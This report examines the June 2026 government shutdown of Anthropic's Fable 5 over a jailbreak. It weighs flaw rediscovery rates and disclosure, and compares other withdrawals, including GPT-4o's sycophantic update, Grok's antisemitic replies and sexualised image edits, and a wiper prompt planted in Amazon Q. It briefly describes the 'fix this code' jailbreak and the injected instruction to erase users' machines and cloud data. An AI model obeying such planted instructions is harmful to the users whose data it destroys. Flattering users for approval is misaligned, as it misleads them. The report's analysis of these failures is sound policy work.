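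Daily token counts are the best evidence against a rush from Fable 5 to GLM. The older GLM model handled about 63 billion tokens a day in the first half of June, but 42, 36 and 50 billion on the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the shutdown. The weekend accounts for some of the dip, but if thousands of Fable 5 users had been looking for a Chinese replacement, Monday should have been busier than usual. GLM traffic jumped only on June 16, the day GLM-5.2 became available to developers.

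Anthropic also kept most of its traffic, which fell by about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth. It had been roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Many people who had tried the new model probably went back to the old ones.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) provides similar evidence. Vercel is a web-hosting company that also routes its customers' requests to many models. Even during its four days online, Fable 5 received only 22 requests for every 100 that went to the older Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's daily traffic grew about fiftyfold between June 16 and the end of the month, but open-weight models had been gaining since April, with their share of tokens rising from 11% that month to 29% in June.

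Anthropic's share of customers' spending through Vercel fell from 65% in May to 61% in June. The share returned to 65% after Fable 5 came back, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026). That looks like a small, temporary loss from the shutdown, although June's share was also similar to April's. Neither Vercel nor OpenRouter published data tracking individual customers from Fable 5 to another model.

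Attackers are a tiny part of this traffic and may choose their tools differently. They care less about price than a company that processes millions of documents does, and more about whether anyone is watching. Anthropic can search Fable 5 customers' data for misuse, but a person who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware leaves no such record. Resilient Cyber reported that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on one test of finding a common type of website vulnerability, while Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored between 32% and 37%. For tasks like that, a takedown could push attackers towards a tool that works about as well and that no developer can monitor.

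## How long an undisclosed flaw stays unknown

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, a government can take an AI system offline without explanation, and attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. But if rediscovery usually happens within weeks, withholding the explanation mainly keeps defenders from learning about the flaw.

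Nobody seems to have measured how often people rediscover jailbreaks. The best evidence comes from two large studies of ordinary software, published in 2017, years before AI tools began finding flaws in large numbers.

### Two studies from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published by the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied software flaws whose finders had kept them secret. RAND got access to the records of a private group that finds such flaws and writes exploits for them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and the researchers checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public.

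They then imagined an organisation that keeps a stockpile of such flaws and regularly throws out the ones that have become public. If it checks once a year, it typically finds that outsiders have published 5.76% of the stockpile since the last check. With checks every 90 days, the figure is 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it is about 40%.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long a flaw stays secret. Many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only those that had become public would have given too low an estimate. They instead used survival analysis, which counts a flaw that is still secret after eight years as having lasted at least eight years. For the 127 exploits with usable records, the average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half.

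*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 records of flaws that people had reported to the software's developers, nearly all of high or critical severity. Overall, 12.7% had a second report from a different party.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
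| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

Second reports of the same flaw often came quickly. Someone had rediscovered 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month and 9.5% within three months. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%.

These are the corrected numbers. The first version of the paper included some duplicates that Google's own testing software had filed automatically, and removing them cut Chrome's rate by about three points. The figure for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, is probably too low. Two teams independently found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records list only one team as the finder.

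### Why the estimates differ

The studies' estimates differ most over short periods, which matter most for a shutdown like Fable 5's. Within three months, outsiders had published under 1% of the flaws in RAND's data, while second finders had reported about 10% of those in Chrome and 20% of those in Android.

Much of the gap probably arises because the two samples contain different kinds of flaws. RAND's sample contained only flaws that experts had turned into working exploits, and people who hunt for those often search differently from people who report bugs. A common way to find bugs is to feed a program junk data until it crashes, which often turns up different flaws from the ones an expert finds by reading the code. Many of the reported flaws in the other sample are easier to find.

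The studies also differ in what counts as a rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart counted one only when the flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues also counted a second private report to the developer. An attacker who finds a flaw and keeps it for later neither publishes nor reports it, so both studies miss the rediscoveries that do the most harm. Herr and colleagues stopped counting once a patch was out, because people then had little reason to report the flaw.

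Some errors have the opposite effect. Researchers read each other's published work and then search the same part of a program, so some of the discoveries the second study counted as independent probably weren't. People also sometimes report the same bug under several names to collect more than one reward.

Over a full year, the two studies' results are closer than their headline numbers. If flaws become public at a constant rate, RAND's average lifetime of 6.9 years means that about 13% become public each year. That is more than double RAND's yearly figure of 5.76% and very close to the 12.7% reported by Herr and colleagues. RAND's two results differ partly because the lifetime estimate leaves out flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. The yearly figure is also a median, so a few years with unusually high rates would barely affect it.

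The higher estimates probably fit a jailbreak like Amazon's better. Amazon's researchers found the technique within two days of Fable 5's release, and its central step was asking the model to "fix this code". Many other users must have typed something similar without thinking of it as an attack. A jailbreak that takes experts weeks of automated testing to find is more like the flaws in RAND's sample.

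Even at Android's rate, a flaw would have had about an 86% chance of going a month without a second report. So on the 2017 figures, keeping a flaw secret would usually have worked for the three weeks that Fable 5 was offline. Secrecy is much less likely to work for a flaw that stays unrepaired for years.

### Searching with AI

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, all equally hard to find, and a government secretly knows one of them. If another team finds five flaws in a year, the government's flaw has a 5% chance of being among them. If AI lets the team find 40, the chance rises to 40%. Real flaws aren't equally hard to find, and two teams using the same model will probably both find the easy ones first, which makes an overlap even more likely. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about the automated tools of their day, because attackers can also use widely available tools.

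AI has increased the number of flaws that people find, as Project Glasswing's results show. In the wp2shell case, a researcher used an AI model in a $25 experiment to find a way to take over servers running software behind about a third of the web. Attackers had already been exploiting one of the flaws two months earlier.

Individual cases don't give a rate, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 counts with recent data. Project Zero and Anthropic have announced shorter deadlines, which suggests that people who handle many reports expect secret flaws to be found sooner, but that is informed judgement rather than measurement. Faster searching also helps defenders, because they can patch the flaws they find first. Even so, a government that relies on silence in 2026 should assume that the old percentages are too low.

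### Disclosure and the speed of repair

The usual argument for publishing a flaw is that publicity pushes the company to fix it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. For example, if a company had a 10% chance each week of patching a secret flaw, publication would raise that to about 25%, and the average wait would fall from ten weeks to four.

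The effect may be smaller now, because the study predates Project Zero's fixed deadlines, which put pressure on a company before anything is public. But some people who report flaws for a living still see a difference. In *Uncoordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Childs (2024) wrote that companies "typically move fast on publicly known bugs", and that this tempts frustrated researchers to publish straight away.

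Childs works for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the companies affected. His main example is a Microsoft flaw that attackers were already using. His team reported it in May 2024, and Microsoft patched it in July. For about two months, the attackers, Microsoft and researchers knew about the flaw while the public didn't. A researcher at the security company Check Point had independently reported the same attack. Childs was annoyed that Microsoft hadn't credited his team, but that doesn't affect the dates.

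### How a patch helps attackers

Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, even if the company says very little about it. Anyone can compare the program before and after the patch to see which lines changed. People who haven't installed the patch are then in more danger than before.

Defenders used to have some time between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit. The median in RAND's data was 22 days, though experts finished almost a third of the exploits within a week. Attackers who start from a patch don't have to search for the flaw, and AI can help them write the exploit.

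Ablon and Bogart accept that many attacks, perhaps most, use flaws that are already public. Publication may still do more good than harm, because users can't install a patch until the company publishes it. But these attacks mean that the best time to publish depends on how quickly users can protect themselves.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Two flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. The news site The Hacker News credits the discovery to researchers at OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Calif.

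*Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that AI agents helped find the flaws. OpenAI said it then led about two months of private work on them. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the announcement.

The AI-assisted researchers had rediscovered one of the flaws about two years after it was first found. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, had found it in 2024 but stalled on a fix. Only a small team of maintainers knew about it, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

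Those two years give evidence for both sides of the argument about secrecy. OpenAI said that AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did, so they may well have stayed secret. But the maintainers had no deadline, and the flaw stayed in PHP throughout. It was fixed only after two months of coordinated work with a publication date.

#### The leak

PHP planned to publish the flaws and the fixes together on Thursday, October 22. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how news of the flaws leaked in several places on October 20. Someone posted about them anonymously on the Hacker News forum, which is unrelated to the news site. The post was removed, but screenshots of it had already spread, as had a screenshot of an attack tool. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and posted their reference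 numbers. PHP moved the release a day earlier, to October 21.

Daubois writes that the leaked information was accurate about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details that would have helped people respond. Many posts recommended changing one setting, while the stopgap that would have helped went unmentioned. For about a day, attackers knew there was something worth finding, and website operators had poor advice and no patch. Taking an AI system offline without an explanation carries a similar risk if the details leak out in pieces.

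Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, also released fixes to its customers before the agreed time. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports don't withstand scrutiny and that releasing the fixes early was the wrong decision.

It is still unclear whether attackers knew about the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17, four days before the patches. If Amazon identified the attempt correctly, someone had either rediscovered a flaw or heard about it from one of the many people working on the fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, adds that several security companies saw attempts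 before the patches were released, but some of those may have come after the leak.

#### Going offline to install the fix

PHP released the fixes on October 21. The FBI advised operators who couldn't update immediately to take their websites offline, and Japan's prime minister gave similar advice. Parts of the Finnish and Japanese governments' websites went down, and Britain warned that some limited services might go down too, according to AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). James Sullivan, a cyber expert at RUSI, called taking a site offline during the repair "good practice".

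Installing the fix wasn't always simple. According to InfoQ, operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Sullivan said some sites stayed down on Thursday because their operators were still waiting for the right patch or testing it. Finland's government website came back with some content missing.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity by attackers began shortly after the patches came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. On the day of the release, Arghire had described the early activity as probing, which doesn't show that any break-in succeeded. Japan's government said it had received no reports of damage.

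If attackers did little damage, it is hard to tell how much the shutdowns helped. Cloudflare and others had protections ready, many operators updated within hours, and the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared. Some victims may also not have noticed a break-in yet. The shutdowns still made sense, because a site can't lose data to an attacker while it is offline.

These were also much better shutdowns than the one in June. Operators closed their own sites, knew why, and could reopen them once they had installed and tested the fix. Anthropic couldn't bring Fable 5 back until the Commerce Department agreed, and there was no published test to pass.

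*Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on October 26 that PHP still had a serious flaw after the two patches, and that this flaw would not get an emergency patch. A website operator can close a site for an afternoon to install an update, but can't do so every time someone finds a flaw, especially if OpenAI is right that such findings will "increase sharply" in the coming months.

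### How far this applies to AI systems

PHP's maintainers needed an enormous number of operators to install their fix, and many never will. The developer of a hosted model can fix it once for everyone and then publish the flaw without exposing customers who are slow to update. Publishing still endangers other companies' models with the same weakness, as well as open-weight models, because old copies can stay in use, like the servers that still run outdated PHP.

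Fewer people can also rediscover a model's flaws while it is offline. While PHP's flaws were secret, anyone could download the language and search it for them. Once Fable 5 was offline, only Anthropic and the testers it let in could search the model. But people could still try out techniques on Claude Opus 4.8 or a Chinese model, and one that worked there might also work on Fable 5 when it returned.

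The comparison is weakest in what counts as a fix. The PHP flaws were in particular lines of code, and The Hacker News could list the four versions that no longer contained them. A jailbreak can't be traced to particular lines, so if someone changes "fix this code" to "make this program more reliable" and gets the same result, it is unclear whether they have rediscovered the old flaw or found a new one. Blocking one technique, as Anthropic's new classifier does, therefore doesn't show that the weakness is gone. Some jailbreaks may be impossible to fix without making the model useless.

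Software has a few cases like this. In 2015 a researcher's company disclosed a group of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. An attacker could exploit the original flaw by sending someone a message. The disclosure showed others where to find more flaws. Herr and colleagues note that the patch left many related flaws in place, and that people rediscovered several of them.

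Even after the flaw behind a jailbreak is repaired, the working prompts can serve as a starting point for the next variation. That is a good reason to give them to other developers before the public. Without seeing the prompts, the public can still learn what the flaw allowed and whether anyone misused it.

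## What happened after other AI systems were withdrawn

Companies and regulators have withdrawn other AI systems, or parts of them, for very different reasons. Most of these withdrawals were narrower than the Fable 5 shutdown, because the developer pulled one version or feature and kept the rest of the service running.

| Withdrawal | What went offline | Who knew the cause | What came out, and when | Repair | Did the problem return? |
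|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | All access from Italy | Regulator and OpenAI | Regulator's reasons, at once | Privacy notices, opt-out form, age check | False statements about people never stopped |
| Cruise, 2023 | Driverless taxis | Cruise | Regulator accused Cruise of withholding footage | Software recall | The San Francisco service never reopened |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | One update | OpenAI | Detailed account within a week | Return to the older version, new tests | The older version probably had a milder form |
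| Grok, July 2025 | Replies on X | xAI, though its owner also blamed something else | Account of the cause after three days | Instructions removed | A different failure six months later |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | One version of a coding tool | Amazon | Security notice, hours after a press report | New version, new credentials | Similar weakness in four other Amazon projects |
| Grok, January 2026 | Some image editing | Unclear | New limits, but not how they worked | Incomplete | It never fully stopped |
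| Fable 5, June 2026 | Both models | Anthropic | Account of the flaw when the controls ended | New classifier | Classifier blocks over 99% of attempts |
| Waymo, May and November 2026 | Freeway rides | Waymo and regulators | Federal recall reports | First fix failed, second unfinished | Yes |

A product that fails twice may have failed in two different ways. A simple test is whether the first repair, if it had worked as the company described, would have prevented the second failure. If so, the old flaw came back, and otherwise the product has a new one.

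### Two explanations within a week

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was far too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

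In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training and more safeguards. Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" but compared the company's longer account, published on May 2, to a good report on a service outage.

In its longer account, OpenAI traced the problem to how it trains its models. The model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a user with no savings asks whether to quit a job and sell candles. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If training averages the two signals, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6. OpenAI believed that something like this had happened, in combination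 with other changes that had looked fine separately, though it called this an early assessment.

OpenAI also admitted that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before release. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The results of its other tests looked good, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. It promised to add a sycophancy test and to let concerns about behaviour block future releases.

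OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update was a good response because an older version was ready and users kept access to ChatGPT. But it only removed what the update had added. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the older version probably had some sycophancy too.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting. Its developer, xAI, paused the replies on the evening of July 8 and explained the failure three days later. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said an update had brought back outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. The company removed instructions one at a time to see which ones caused the behaviour. Those responsible included instructions not to fear offending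 people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to answer hateful posts with hateful replies.

xAI deleted the old code and published Grok's new system prompt, so anyone could check that the lines were gone. But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave a different explanation almost at once. In a post of July 12 quoted by Maginative, he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

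The two explanations can both be right, since the instructions may have brought out something that Grok had learned in training. Deleting the instructions removed the flaw only if they were the whole cause. If the model also contributed, the deletion only contained the flaw, and a user or a later update could bring the behaviour back.

Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI blamed different lines, which it said had come in through old code. Someone who checked only the public instructions before July 8 might have missed them.

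### A version removed before users knew

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In July 2025, a hacker inserted an instruction into its extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, telling the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud data. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker claimed to have submitted a change to the extension's public code on July 13, and Amazon shipped the instruction to users in version 1.84.0 on July 17.

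The public learned of this on the morning of July 23 from 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. By then Amazon had already removed the version from the marketplace. Corey Quinn complained in the newsletter Last Week in AWS that Amazon had removed it without a security notice or a changelog entry. He wrote that the bad version had been the default for about two days. If he was right, Amazon had replaced it about four days before users heard why.

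Quinn wrote before Amazon published a fairly detailed notice that evening, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (AWS, 2025). According to the notice, an access token with too many permissions let the hacker add code that went automatically into a release. By then, Amazon had replaced the token, deleted the code and released version 1.85.0.

The notice also shows why removing the version quietly wasn't enough. Amazon could stop new downloads, but the malicious code remained on the computers of people who had installed version 1.84.0 and in any copies other developers had made. Amazon told both groups to stop using it. Someone who read only Amazon's earlier press statement, as Quinn quoted it, would have thought updating was just "an added precaution".

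Amazon was lucky that the instruction didn't work. According to the notice, a syntax error kept it from running. Quinn had doubted that Amazon could know no customer was harmed, because the instruction recorded its deletions only on the victim's own computer. The syntax error largely resolves that doubt, since the code couldn't have deleted anything without running. However, the security company Wiz later wrote that the code did run on users' machines and failed because of a typo. The attack failed in both accounts, but a working version could have done a lot of damage in the days before the notice.

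The publicity helped expose other flaws, which a silent removal couldn't have done. Wiz's *CodeBreach* says the Amazon Q attack prompted Wiz's researchers to look at how Amazon protected its other public projects. They found that outsiders could get past the protection in four more projects. One was a programming library that Wiz found in 66% of cloud environments and that Amazon's own customer console uses. An attacker who took it over could have reached far more people than the Amazon Q hacker did.

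Wiz reported the weakness to Amazon privately on August 25, 2025, and published its findings in January 2026. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the four projects were affected and says that Amazon fixed the main problem within 48 hours. Amazon then checked all its other public projects and found no sign that anyone else had used the weakness.

Wiz also found a gap in the earlier repair. After the July attack, Amazon had changed its build system, the service that turns source code into finished software, to make credentials harder to steal from memory. The change missed one process, and Wiz got the credentials from there. Amazon knew the cause and had good reason to fix it, but it fixed only part of the problem and learned about the rest when outsiders tested the repair. Wiz sells security products and benefits from dramatic findings, but Amazon's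 notice supports most of its account.

The extension has had other flaws since. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes malicious files that could make the assistant run commands, and AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) includes a flaw in which opening a malicious project could do the same. Replacing the token and deleting the hacker's code could not have prevented either flaw.

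### Limits on Grok that didn't stop the images

Grok failed again around the end of 2025, when X users asked it to alter photos of real people, including children, and it undressed them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. This was a new failure in the sense that the first repair would not have prevented it, since the instructions xAI removed in July had nothing to do with editing photos.

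xAI restricted the feature in steps. On January 9 it limited image generation on X to paying users, but the separate Grok app still let anyone make images, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported.

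The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters reporters then tested whether the new limits worked. Nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance. X and xAI didn't answer when the reporters asked whether they had changed anything in between.

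Grok's public account had stopped producing the images in large numbers, so the limits reduced exposure, but the chatbot would still make them in private. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests, which shows that a much better fix was possible.

This case is weaker evidence for the critics of undisclosed takedowns than it first appears. xAI didn't explain its changes and the behaviour continued, but secrecy probably didn't prevent the repair. The company had its own model, thousands of public examples of the problem and competitors that had already solved it. Vergnolle points instead to a lack of effort. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for a chatbot with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

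The missing explanation mattered more to outsiders, who could only find out whether the limits worked by testing Grok themselves. They could do that because Grok was still online.

Regulators have been much slower than the reporters. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still carried explicit images. Their presence alone doesn't show that the repair had failed again, since images can stay online long after a model stops making them. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the British regulator Ofcom had disclosed further restrictions on Grok but still hadn't decided whether X broke the law. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk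 reports to the Commission had mentioned Grok as a possible risk.

### When a regulator orders the withdrawal

Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT is an early example of a government taking a chatbot offline. The country's data-protection authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's personal data, didn't check users' ages, and let ChatGPT give false information about people. OpenAI cut off Italian users at the end of March. In April the authority published a list of requirements for the company, and ChatGPT returned on April 28 with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for people who didn't want OpenAI to train on their data.

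OpenAI met most of the conditions by changing its website. The one problem in the model itself was that it made false statements about people. OpenAI couldn't correct these, so it offered to delete the information instead, and the authority accepted this partial remedy. OpenAI and the public knew what it had to do to reopen, whereas Anthropic had no such list of conditions in June 2026.

The Cruise case shows how a company can lose more by withholding information about a flaw than by having the flaw. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said it did so partly because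 Cruise hadn't shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video.

Cruise could repair the software fairly easily. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars and changed how they behave after a crash. But a regulator that can't trust a company's account of an accident has little reason to believe what it says about the repair. Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco never reopened, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

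Three years later the same department dealt with Waymo, which has been much more open about its flaw but hasn't managed to fix it. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, sets out the sequence:

1. In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway rides after its driverless cars had driven into closed construction zones.
2. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases.
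3. Later in the year it resumed the rides.
4. On November 5 three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco.
5. On November 11 the DMV barred it from the state's freeways.

*Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reported that the June recall covered more than 3,800 cars. Some had driven past signs saying a ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. So the company, two regulators and the public all knew about the flaw, and Waymo had taken the affected service offline while it worked on a fix. Waymo did nearly everything that critics of silent takedowns ask for, but its cars still drove into closed lanes when the service came back.

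The second recall, in November, covered 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The incidents averaged about two a week, and none caused a collision or an injury. Waymo called them "largely isolated", but the DMV saw a pattern that the earlier corrective steps hadn't fixed. The DMV has the better argument, because the June repair was supposed to keep the cars out of closed freeways. These incidents repeated the old flaw, even if the software failed for a slightly different reason each time.

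Two other Waymo problems are separate from this one. On November 6, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. This was a new failure, since a better detector of construction zones probably wouldn't have helped. The other problem is that Waymo's cars passed school buses with flashing red lights, which Waymo tried to fix with a software update in late 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into the update because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. That would make it a second flaw that continued after Waymo announced a fix.

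The fix for Waymo's other November recall has not publicly failed, but it is too early to know whether it will hold. That recall concerned cars that didn't respond properly to police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision, and Waymo had finished updating the software about two weeks before it filed the recall.

Disclosure was also less complete in November than the recall reports suggest. The DMV's November 11 order did not become public until a newspaper reported it on November 17, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then extended the pause to its other cities. Passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin had probably kept riding on freeways for several days, unaware that California had called the same system "an imminent hazard to public safety".

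The restriction is well designed. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the company can collect evidence of a repair on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel, without carrying passengers there in driverless cars. To resume freeway service, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't said how many test miles would be enough or how long its review will take.

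The pause may also make some trips less safe. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and some passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human instead. But the 82% figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the company's record on freeways alone could be better or worse.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases the developer could find out what had gone wrong within days. Making the repair work was usually harder, and companies judged poorly whether they had succeeded. Outsiders or events on the road exposed the gaps in Amazon's, X's and Waymo's repairs, which suggests that an independent test before the system returns is at least as valuable as an early explanation.

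An explanation still helped when other people could act on it. Amazon Q users could delete the bad version, and Wiz knew where to look for the same weakness. ChatGPT users had nothing to install after the GPT-4o rollback, but the explanation gave other developers a reason to check how they used thumbs-up ratings.

The risk of explaining a flaw also depends on the kind of harm. GPT-4o flattered ordinary users and Waymo's cars drove into roadworks by themselves, so publishing the cause gave attackers very little. Publishing details of a jailbreak or a stolen token is riskier because someone else can use them. Amazon and Anthropic published their accounts after they had a repair ready. OpenAI's openness about GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about how soon a developer should publish a jailbreak.

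Eight cases are also too few to show that disclosure leads to repair. The companies differ in skill and motivation as well as openness, and a developer that takes safety seriously may be more likely both to explain a flaw and to fix it.

### Withdrawals that nobody notices

The cases that reach the press are not a fair sample, because a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone, and users may attribute any difference to chance. OpenAI didn't announce the April update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If fewer people had noticed the flattery, the company could have reversed the update without announcing that either. The Amazon Q case became public because the hacker talked to a journalist.

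The known cases probably make silent withdrawals look worse than they are. Suppose companies quietly withdraw ten faulty systems and repair eight of them properly. Only the two failures become public, when the flaw comes back. Anyone who counted the known cases would conclude that silent withdrawals always fail, although eight out of ten worked.

The strongest cases against withdrawing a system without disclosing the flaw are also the hardest to find. A company may quietly withdraw a system after the flaw has already harmed people, and the victims may never connect the harm with the system. Or the flaw may stay in another company's product because nobody there knew to look for it.

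## What laws and industry procedures require to be disclosed

A company or government can withdraw an AI system without explaining why, unless a rule requires an explanation. Existing rules can be compared by who can order a withdrawal, who must be told the reason, how soon they must be told, and who decides whether the system may return.

### The power behind the June order

The export-control power that the Commerce Department used in June lets the department decide when access ends and resumes. The department must tell the company that a licence is required, but it does not have to tell users, other developers or the public. It has no deadline for reviewing the restriction.

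The export rules don't appear to require the department to show the company its evidence either. The department can send this kind of letter once it finds an "unacceptable risk". The 2018 export-control law also exempts most such decisions from the normal procedures for federal agencies, including public comment and the usual route to court review. So the government probably didn't break any export rule by describing its evidence about Fable 5 only verbally.

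The Constitution may give companies more protection. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up its wind farms near a US Navy site. The court held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. But that case was about foreign investment, and a court might treat an export licence differently.

In practice, how much Anthropic learned depended on negotiation. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh, a Baker McKenzie lawyer who hadn't seen the order, expected the company to find out more over the following days as it worked with officials. Outsiders knew even less. Steptoe reported that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme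 national-security hawkery".

### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the takedown, the president signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order under which developers can volunteer to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so disclosure is at the officials' discretion.

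The executive order states that its section on releasing models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for new ones. The Commerce Department then required a licence for exports under a different law. This doesn't legally conflict with the order, which left such existing powers alone, but Hengesbaugh found the takedown unexpected after an order he called "commercially friendly". The order has no procedure for taking a model offline or bringing one back.

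It does create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 30 days to form it with any AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to join. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep teams from duplicating each other's searches, confirm the vulnerabilities they find, and coordinate the patches. Anthropic promised to take part.

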